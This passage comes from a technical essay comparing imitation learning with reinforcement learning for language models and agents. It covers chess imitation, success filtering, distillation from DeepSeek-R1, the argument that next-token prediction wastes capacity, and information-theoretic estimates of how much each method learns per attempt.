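A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the 1,500 data, as this explanation predicts. However, this check left out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat, and they did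 it after getting the result it was meant to explain.

Majority voting also fails when most demonstrators share a mistake. In the three-action task, the demonstrators choose A 70% of the time, so a low-temperature imitator always chooses A and succeeds 50% of the time, as often as before. It also stops choosing C, the best action. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

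### Keeping only the successes

If someone can score the attempts, an imitator can do better than take a vote by training only on the successes. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of an action in the data, $r(a)$ its chance of success, and $J$ the overall success rate. Among the successful attempts, the share of each action is

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,r(a)}{J}$$

and a model that imitates these attempts has a success rate of

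$$J' = J + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{J}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ measures how much the chance of success varies between the actions in the data. For a single decision, then, filtering always helps unless all of the actions are equally good. In the three-action task the variance is 0.024, so one round of filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 54.8%. The first round can use the demonstrators' own attempts. After that the model has to make new attempts, keep those that succeed, and train on them in turn.

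| Rounds of filtering | Share of action C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 44% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 98% | 89.2% |

Repeated passes over fresh attempts therefore improve the model much more than a single pass over fixed data. Like RL, the procedure can't discover an action that the model never tries. The distinction between imitation and RL is partly a matter of terminology here, since one step of the procedure can be equivalent to a step of the simplest policy gradient method.

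Language-model developers use this method on written reasoning. STaR, an early example, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those that reach the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's training included one such round. The version after this round scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, up from 74.0% for the version before it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose only from 63.5% to 64.6%. DeepSeek added other kinds of data in the same round, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of filtering.

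### Asking for a high score

Another approach keeps the failed attempts that filtering discards and labels every attempt with its return, so the model learns which actions tend to go with high returns and which with low ones. A user then asks for a high return, and the model produces matching actions. Decision Transformer, a 2021 system, works this way. Zhang and colleagues describe it as another way to surpass the demonstrators, since a user can ask for a higher return than any in the training data. The model has no examples of such returns, so it has to extrapolate what a better attempt would look like.

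A more basic problem appears when luck affects the result. Suppose the model learned from attempts at the three-action task labeled "success" or "failure", and a user asks for success. The model chooses each action as often as it appears among the successes, which is 70% for A, 12% for B and 18% for C. These shares and the resulting success rate of 54.8% are the same as after one round of filtering. Although C succeeds 90% of the time, the model mostly chooses A, because A was so common in the data that it produced most of the successes.

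Luck can also make the model's choice worse than the average demonstrator's. Imagine a choice between a guaranteed £5 and a lottery ticket that pays £10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who got £10 had chosen the ticket, so a model asked for £10 will always choose the ticket and win £1 on average. The association it learned is correct, but asking for £10 doesn't make the ticket more likely to win. An RL agent would compare the two choices' average payoffs and take the £5.

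The problem disappears without luck, because the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result. Asking for the highest recorded return retrieves an action that led to it. Many agent tasks involve luck, which can come from dice, other people's choices, or web pages that change between visits.

### Copying a stronger teacher

An imitator can easily surpass one group of demonstrators by copying a better one. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a program far stronger than any person, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these estimates rather than the moves the humans played. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks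 the best, without any search.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have memorised its moves, since almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. The human games supplied only the positions, so the players' weakness did little to limit the network.

The network did not beat its teacher, Stockfish, however. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2,299, while Stockfish, given the same thinking time it had used to label the data, was rated 2,711. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and Stockfish solved 99.8%. The network's 2,895 rating can't be compared with Stockfish's 2,711 because the network earned it against people. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was also only 2,299.

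DeepSeek ran a similar comparison on language models, and also compared imitation directly with RL. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, using RL on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It also trained a Qwen model of the same size by distillation, using SFT on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

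| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model beat the RL-trained model on all four tests, and the teacher beat both. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, also beating the 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL. So the smaller networks were large enough to learn the skill, but RL did not produce it in them.

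*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to exploration: small models rarely find good reasoning strategies, but can imitate them once a larger model has found them. This is plausible. DeepSeek found early on that RL barely improved the AIME scores of its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw large gains only with bigger ones. But none of these experiments varied exploration while holding everything else fixed. A longer RL run or a better algorithm might have closed some of the gap.

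A single-attempt score can also rise because a model more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) therefore compares models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With a large $k$, this gives an idea of which problems a model can solve at all. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter base model, a version trained with RL, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every $k$, which suggests that it had learned new ways of solving problems from its teacher. The RL-trained model did not similarly expand what the base model could solve. However, these were two particular training runs, and they differed in far more than the choice between RL and distillation.

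### Where did the teacher's ability come from?

When an imitator is strong because it copied a stronger teacher, we still have to explain how the teacher became strong. Stockfish's strength comes mostly from search and human knowledge. It examines huge numbers of possible continuations and judges the resulting positions with a small neural network. According to Ruoss and colleagues, that network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb from human chess. People can therefore build a superhuman teacher without RL if they can write a good search program for the task.

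R1's ability came from both imitation and RL. DeepSeek showed what RL added by training another model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL and no SFT. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. After 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base by more conventional SFT and RL, scored 39.2%. During RL, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although this training included no worked solutions for it to imitate.

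However, the base model had already learned a great deal from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this text contained much mathematics and code, so the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose, but through them R1-Zero may have learned from another company's stronger models before its own RL began.

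To address this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so the base model can't have learned from o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of the 2025 problems, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-following version. So RL can improve mathematical reasoning without a reasoning model to copy from, although this small model still scored far below R1-Zero.

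None of this shows that R1 surpassed the best people in its training data. On the 2025 AIME paper that DeepSeek used, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and human participants solved 6.2. But the internet contains the work of professional mathematicians, who are much better than the average participant. R1 shows that RL can make a model perform much better than it does by default after imitation, whereas AlphaGo Zero is evidence that RL can surpass human experts.

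### How strong is the ceiling?

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that human expert data "may impose a ceiling". DeepSeek made the stronger claim in 2025 that models that imitate human reasoning are inherently limited by the examples people provide. The more cautious 2017 wording fits the evidence better.

Under the assumptions of the *Transcendence* proof, a model that samples from what it has learned will perform only as well as its demonstrators do on average. To do better, it needs something else, such as a way to cancel out the demonstrators' separate mistakes, a score for each attempt, or a better teacher. Recordings of what people did can't, by themselves, show that an action people avoid would have worked better. In the three-action task, no amount of data on how often the demonstrators chose each action would reveal that C is best.

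But even when an imitator can't choose a better action at any step than the best one recorded, it can perform far better than any demonstrator over a long task. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and one mistake ruins it. People who choose correctly 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, will complete it only 1.5% of the time. If they make different mistakes, a model that follows the majority might choose correctly 99% of the time. It would then complete the task 67% of the time, using only actions that the demonstrators took.

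Imitation also has no single performance ceiling, because a model can imitate other models, search programs, or its own best attempts, and these can be better than people. But imitation alone can't establish that an unfamiliar action works. AlphaGo Zero used search and the results of games for this, and R1-Zero used a program that checked answers. Once DeepSeek's large model had found better ways to reason, smaller models learned them more successfully by copying it than through their own RL.

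## Does next-token prediction spend capacity on what does not matter for the goal?

One argument for RL is that a network has limited capacity, and imitation uses some of it on details that don't affect whether an agent succeeds. A model trained on web text learns authors' names, spelling habits and page templates. A small model trained to copy a larger one learns the larger model's phrasing and layout along with its reasoning.

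The argument is that the next-token loss gives every token the same weight, but a finite network can't fit everything in its training text, so training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. Wording, names and formatting take up most of the tokens, so they may account for most of the possible reduction. The network may then have no room for features that affect only a few tokens, even if those tokens decide whether the agent reaches its goal.

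Suppose the record of a task is 1,000 tokens long and ten of those tokens are decisions that determine success, such as which file to edit. The network gives the right choice a probability of 0.55 at each decision, and it has room to learn one more skill. The table lists reductions in loss in nats, the unit for a loss computed with natural logarithms.

| Skill learned | Tokens affected | Saving per token | Total saving | Chance of getting all ten decisions right |
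|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.25% |
| Decisions | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 38% |

Training on likelihood favors style, because learning style reduces the loss almost twice as much as learning the decisions. Reducing the loss by 0.5 nats on each decision would have raised the probability of getting each one right from 0.55 to about 0.91, and the chance of getting all ten right from about 1 in 400 to more than 1 in 3. An outcome reward would favor the decisions instead, since better style doesn't change the success rate. But an agent that succeeds once in 400 attempts gives RL very little to reinforce, so learning the decisions this way might take a long time.

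The outcome also depends on how many decisions the record contains and how much capacity each skill needs. If the record contained 20 decisions, learning them would reduce the loss by 10 nats and learning style would reduce it by 9.8, so maximizing likelihood would favor learning the decisions. If style took up three times as much of the network as the decisions did, it would reduce the loss by only 3.3 nats per unit of capacity, and a small network would do better to learn the decisions first. Tokens with equal weight in the loss can also have unequal influence on training. A token that the network already predicts with a probability of 0.999 has a loss of only 0.001 and barely changes the parameters.

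Next-token prediction could waste capacity, compute, or data. It wastes capacity if the network's parameters hold useless features in place of useful ones, compute if it processes tokens that teach the agent little, and data if another method would learn more from the same text. A network with spare capacity could still waste compute and data, so evidence about one kind of waste doesn't settle whether the others occur.

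### When a network ignores rare knowledge

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turn the first half of the argument into a theory and test it. They compare a network to a knapsack packed with the items that give the most value for their size. In their theory, the value of a piece of knowledge is how much it reduces the loss.

Suppose a share $r$ of the training text consists of facts about one subject, and each fact comes up with probability $p$ within that share. Storing one more bit about the facts then reduces the total loss by $rp$. The rest is ordinary web text. Gu and colleagues assume that the best possible loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, which is the pattern researchers usually see in pretraining. One more bit spent on web text therefore saves $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. This saving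 shrinks as the network grows, because a larger network has already learned the most useful patterns. An ideal learner starts storing the facts only when they become the better use of space:

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Below this threshold it stores none of them, even if it has enough capacity to hold them all.

To test this, Gu and colleagues invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed short biographies with web text and trained networks of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. A network of 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and it improved steadily only above 30%. A network of 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they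 made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy at 40%.

More training made little difference below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller network trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Deleting biographies worked much better. When Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the 1.28 million, the larger network's accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5%. Keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. With fewer people in the data, each biography appeared more often, which made it worth using some of the network's capacity to store it.

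Gu and colleagues also found similar thresholds for a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, when they mixed in examples of it. The number of words used to state a fact also affects learning. In further training on Wikipedia biographies, they added compact versions that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these contained 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the network learned 20 times as many facts. A compact version uses fewer tokens per fact, so the same amount of text can repeat each fact more often.

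These experiments are good evidence that likelihood training can fail to teach a model useful knowledge because that knowledge is rare in the data. They don't show that trivial details displaced it, because the competing material was general web text, which teaches grammar and a great deal about the world and is at least as relevant to most goals as a list of invented people. Gu and colleagues didn't train any networks with RL, so their results don't show whether training on a reward would have used the capacity better. Their remedies change the training data but still use next-token prediction.

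### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

The argument has a longer history in model-based RL, where an agent plans with a learned world model. Developers usually train the world model to give high likelihood to the next state, hoping that better predictions will lead to better control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) found that they did not always do so. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few states that matter for the task, while a model that is less accurate overall can be right in those states. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played better.

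Christopher Grimm and colleagues, including David Silver, proposed a different target in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent planning with a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$ uses its model to calculate

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big]\Big]$$

This is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that it leads to. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answers in both. For the thermostat described earlier, a model that predicts the temperature but leaves out the colour of the walls would qualify.

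Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with likelihood-trained ones on small tasks while limiting the models' capacity, and the value-equivalent models led to better decisions. This is much closer to a direct test of wasted capacity than the biography experiments, because it compares two objectives at the same limited size. But the tasks were far simpler than anything a language model does, and their rewards were known in advance.

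The same idea can apply to how an agent represents what it sees. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), Amy Zhang and colleagues trained a network to place two situations close together if they led to similar rewards now and later. The target distance between situations $i$ and $j$ was

$$d(i,j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(P_i, P_j)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the immediate rewards and $W$ measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are. Two photographs of the same traffic under different clouds should therefore get nearly the same representation. A network that had to reconstruct the images would need to store the clouds. Zhang and her colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with distracting videos playing in the background, where it performed very well. In a simulated motorway drive, it learned to ignore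 clouds, weather and the time of day.

### Choosing which tokens to train on

Language-model developers can also keep training by imitation without weighting every token equally. An early example, *Rho-1* (2024), kept the next-token loss but applied it only to the tokens where the model's loss most exceeded that of a reference model trained on high-quality text. This improved results in both mathematics and general pretraining. The reference model is trained without a reward or goal, so the selection favours tokens that seem learnable and typical of good text.

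Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, selected tokens during RL instead. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of each possible token. The entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of about a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote while solving AIME problems. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The uncertain tokens were often words like "however", "suppose" and "since", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. Most of the predictable tokens finished a word, a piece of code or a formula.

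Wang and colleagues then trained three base models with RL on about 17,000 maths problems. One version updated the model on every token it wrote, and the other on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives the average score on six maths tests.

| Base model | Score, all tokens | Score, top 20% only | Average response length, all tokens | Average response length, top 20% only |
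|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Ignoring 80% of the tokens in training did not harm the smallest model and improved the larger ones. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only that 80%, its performance fell substantially. Some of this is unsurprising, since a token with a probability close to 1 contributes only a tiny gradient even when it is included. The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain that way.

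Limited capacity doesn't explain it well either. If predictable tokens were using up limited capacity, the smallest model should have gained most from ignoring them, but it gained least. Wang and colleagues think the selection encourages exploration by keeping the model's predictions less certain at the points where its reasoning can branch. They think the smallest model may lack the capacity to benefit. The method probably doesn't save much compute, since the model still has to generate every token and its responses become longer. High entropy is also only a rough sign of importance. A model may split its probability between "thus" and "so" when the choice doesn't matter, and it may give high probability to a wrong digit that ruins the answer.

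### What happens without the easy tokens?

*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a combination of the two objectives during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. At selected positions in mathematical text, the model wrote out its reasoning and then guessed the next token. It earned a reward for matching the real token and a smaller one for keeping its reasoning to a set length. It trained on the remaining tokens, most of them easy to predict, with ordinary next-token prediction.

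Starting from Qwen3-14B, the combined method predicted 59.1% of the test tokens correctly, compared with 42.4% without the next-token loss. Easy tokens accounted for part of the drop, but accuracy on hard tokens also fell, from 44.6% to 29.4%. The model may therefore have learned something from the easy tokens that helped with the hard ones, or the extra loss may simply have made training more effective.

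The test favours next-token training because it measures what the loss directly improves. Tian and colleagues used only 200 evaluation examples and did not report the same comparison on maths problems. The full method did help on maths, where the model solved 64.3% of a set of problems after a further round of RL, compared with 54.2% for the original Qwen3-14B after the same RL.

The two studies seem to disagree about predictable tokens, but their tokens come from different sources. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model generated the tokens itself, so the ones it chose confidently contained little new information. Tian and colleagues used text written by other people, which can correct the model or give it new information even when most of the words are easy to predict. Training could reasonably skip the routine parts of an agent's own attempts while still including those of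 a textbook.

### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

Some researchers bring RL into training on ordinary text by rewarding a model for useful reasoning. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a "thought" $c$ before it predicts the next token $x$. The reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

$$\text{reward} = \log \frac{p(x \mid h, c)}{q(x \mid h)}$$

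Here $h$ is the text so far, $p$ is the model's probability for the real token after the thought, and $q$ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If a thought raises the probability of the real token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The trainer compares several thoughts for the same token and makes the better ones more likely. RLP updates the model only through the thought tokens and has no separate next-token loss.

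Thinking before predicting a token takes a lot of compute because the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to one randomly chosen token per document. They compared it with further next-token training of Qwen3-1.7B, first on the same amount of text and then with the same amount of compute. The scores are averages over maths and science tests.

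| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

RLP did better than next-token prediction with the same compute and about one thirty-fifth of the text. This is direct evidence that next-token prediction can make poorer use of compute and data, at least for further training of a small model tested on reasoning. The comparison doesn't measure wasted capacity, because both methods trained the same network and nobody checked what its parameters stored.

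Much of RLP's advantage disappeared after the usual later stages of training. In a separate run on a billion tokens of general pretraining text, RLP led next-token training on the same text by 5.2 points. After both models went through the same SFT and RL, the lead was 2.6 points. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over a version with ordinary pretraining shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with later training. The RLP models did keep improving, but the others improved more, so ordinary post-training evidently gave them much of what the RLP models had learned earlier.

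RLP also still relies on predicting text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward for a thought equals the amount by which it reduces next-token loss. A thought that helps the model predict an author's wording therefore gets the same reward as one that helps it finish a proof, if both improve the prediction equally. RLP lets the model reason before it predicts and favours tokens that reasoning can help with, but it doesn't identify which tokens matter for a goal.

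*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reduces the importance of wording more directly. Its method, RLPT, trains the model to reason and then predict the next sentence or fill in a missing one. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the real text, even if the words differ, and 0 otherwise. The model can therefore earn full reward without learning the author's style, although it still has to predict what the author chose to write about.

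Before this training, Li and colleagues used SFT to teach the base models to follow instructions. RLPT raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from 31.3% to 39.4%, and on the 2024 AIME from 20.6% to 27.2%. After further RL on problems with checkable answers, the AIME score was 29.9%, compared with 27.6% for the same RL without RLPT. These comparisons show that RLPT helped, but not that it beat next-token training with equal compute. Li and colleagues also included selected question-and-answer data for mathematics, so the improvement in mathematics did not come from ordinary web text alone.

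### The case for pretraining with rewards

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and proposes replacing the initial next-token training. The proposal is based on a different weakness of next-token prediction, which is that a model can reduce its loss by using superficial patterns even when it has ample capacity to learn something better. For example, a model that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" may learn that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Han and colleagues suspect that such habits trap a model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve, and that later RL struggles to get it out.

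One experiment tested part of this idea in 9 × 9 Go. An agent that learned only from reward won every game against an agent trained only to imitate games by the top 100 players. The reward-only agent also played agents that began with imitation and then trained with RL under a KL penalty, which kept them close to the imitator. It won 66% of games when the penalty weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

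The size of the penalty clearly affected these results, so they are weaker evidence against starting with imitation. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of agent could reach the same policy without the penalty, given unlimited training. They argue that language models usually need the penalty because, without it, the models start to write gibberish that still earns reward. However, Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both improved their models' reasoning without the penalty. The rewards they used were fairly hard to exploit, so the penalty may still be necessary for other tasks.

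Han and colleagues asked the language model Qwen 1.5B to pick out vectors at right angles to a given vector. The base model got 89% of the test questions right, and RL raised this to 93%. When they used SFT on answers without working before RL, the model got every training question right but only 80% of the test questions. The SFT had taught it to answer immediately, so it no longer wrote the intermediate steps that RL could have reinforced. Limited capacity can't be the cause, because the same network did better with RL alone. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after SFT on full solutions.

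Han and colleagues also gave six models from 2024 simple problems in two deliberately obscure programming languages, along with the rules and examples. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other, although they could easily solve such problems in Python. This suggests that their skills depended too much on familiar notation. It doesn't show that pretraining with rewards would fix this, since all six models were pretrained with next-token prediction.

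Han and colleagues also did not train a language model from scratch with rewards. They say that a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens makes this infeasible, because random strings of words almost never solve a problem. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary, such as logic games, and later transferring the reasoning skills to language. They would also store knowledge in a separate memory instead of in the reasoning network, which would free up capacity there. This remains a proposal, and they acknowledge that skills from artificial tasks might not transfer.

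### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The capacity argument is stronger when the goal is known. A model answering questions about chess history needs the players' names, which a chess-playing program can ignore. Similarly, an agent helping a novelist needs a good command of style, which is a distraction for an agent fixing software. In the worked example, ten tokens out of 1,000 mattered to one user, but if 100 users each cared about a different ten, all 1,000 would matter to someone.

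Grimm and colleagues proved that adding more policies and value functions leaves fewer models that qualify as value equivalent, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. A system that has to serve every possible goal therefore can't safely leave out any detail of the environment. Real users have a more limited range of goals, so some details are probably useless to nearly all users. But developers don't know all those goals when pretraining begins, and a broad objective means they don't have to guess.

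Knowledge and reasoning can also be hard to separate. Han and colleagues give the example of someone pouring very hot coffee into a cup. A model may predict a porcelain cup instead of a metal one because "porcelain cup" appears more often in its training data, or because it infers that metal would get too hot. A feature learned to predict wording may later help the model make a decision.

Another reply is that a larger model can learn both. With room for both skills, the network in the worked example would save 14.9 nats and also get the benefit of better decisions. Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency for learning a fact fell with model size $M$ roughly as $M^{-1.15}$, close to the $M^{-1.28}$ their theory predicted. At the measured rate, a network ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They saw a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models,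 where larger versions generally answered questions about more obscure subjects. Increasing model size therefore weakens the argument about any particular skill, but some knowledge will still be too rare for even the largest model to learn, and many agents have to run on smaller ones.

Developers can also give important material more weight without using RL. Doubling the weight of the ten decisions in the worked example would raise their saving to 10 nats, just above the 9.9 for style. SFT does something similar on a larger scale by replacing general web text with chosen demonstrations. But it is hard to know which tokens to favour. With RL, the developer needs only a way to score the result, because training doesn't consistently push the model toward or away from changes that don't affect the score.

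An agent that learns only what affects its reward may be unprepared for a new goal. A driving agent rewarded for staying in its lane could learn to ignore road signs, since they don't affect its score. If its user later asked it to drive to a particular town, it would have to learn to read signs from scratch. A network that had learned to predict the whole scene might already recognise them, although representing them would have used capacity without helping it stay in its lane.

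## How much does each method learn from an example, and at what cost?

Next-token prediction corrects the model at every token of a text, while an outcome reward gives one number for a whole attempt, however long it was. The information in both signals can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gave the real next token a probability of $p$, seeing that token provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and 6.6 bits for $p = 0.01$.

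With a pass-or-fail reward, the information depends on how uncertain the result was. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per attempt is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In RL, a pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt at a 50% success rate, about 0.08 bits at 1%, and nothing if the model never succeeds. If a question has a one-token answer that the model gets right 1% of the time, a demonstration of the answer provides 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as an average attempt. The limit is also about 0.08 bits at a 99% success rate, so RL gets little information per attempt when developers are trying to make a good agent extremely reliable.

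Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues at the company, sketches a proof that policy-gradient updates can't get around this limit. An update $G$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability multiplied by the advantage $A$. The gradient depends only on the policy and the attempt, so any information about the reward function $R$ has to come through the advantage:

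$$I(G; R) \le H(A)$$

Here $I$ is the information the update gives about the reward function, given the training so far, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. A pass-or-fail score therefore gives at most 1 bit per attempt, no matter how many tokens the attempt contains or how many parameters the model has.

### Why RL from scratch stalls on hard tasks

A group of $N$ attempts at one problem produces an update when it includes both successes and failures. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance of this as $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. The table applies both formulas to groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

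| Success rate | Maximum information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts produce an update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |
| 0% | 0 bits | 0% |

An untrained network that has to write a program or book a flight almost never succeeds, so it is effectively in the bottom row. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produced successes. Most tasks don't guarantee a success, so language-model developers rely on pretraining and SFT to produce the first ones.

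However, ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, argues that this is why mid-training has become important. Mid-training on examples of agent-like behaviour raises the success rate and leaves less for RL to change. If it raised the rate from 0.1% to 10%, about 50 times as many groups of 16 would produce an update.

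### Ord's estimate for frontier models

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information is available from the two methods. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that the next token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

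For RL, Ord assumed one pass-or-fail score per attempt, which provides at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so RL on such problems provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, he used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million of these tokens, which gives at most 1 bit per million tokens.

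On these figures, pretraining on 10 million tokens provides about 30 million bits of information. In RL, the same number of tokens provides at most 1,000 bits if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and at most 10 bits if each takes a million. Ord concludes that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does, and that the gap will widen as developers train agents on longer tasks.

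DeepSeek's figures allow a rough comparison of how much information RL and pretraining provide per GPU-hour (an hour of work by one AI chip). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The model made 5.3 million attempts during RL, and each provided at most one bit, so it received at most 53 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each provided about 17 million bits per GPU-hour, which is about 300,000 times as much.

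Ord suspects that RL will produce narrower abilities than pretraining does. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't specifically target, and models such as GPT-3 turned out to have abilities that surprised their makers. He expects RL to produce great skill at the tasks developers choose but fewer unplanned abilities. He cites DeepMind's early work on Atari games, where training an agent on one game with RL usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. He presents his prediction about breadth as a hypothesis, and counting bits can't establish it, because the count doesn't measure how widely a lesson applies.

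His figures are also upper limits, as he points out, so a model may learn much less from either method. The estimate for pretraining is especially generous because text is full of chance details. A model that already knows a coin is fair still gets 1 bit from each recorded toss, but this doesn't help it predict the next one.

### How much is a bit worth?

R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits were enough to raise its AIME score about fivefold, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves. Ord accepts that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is.

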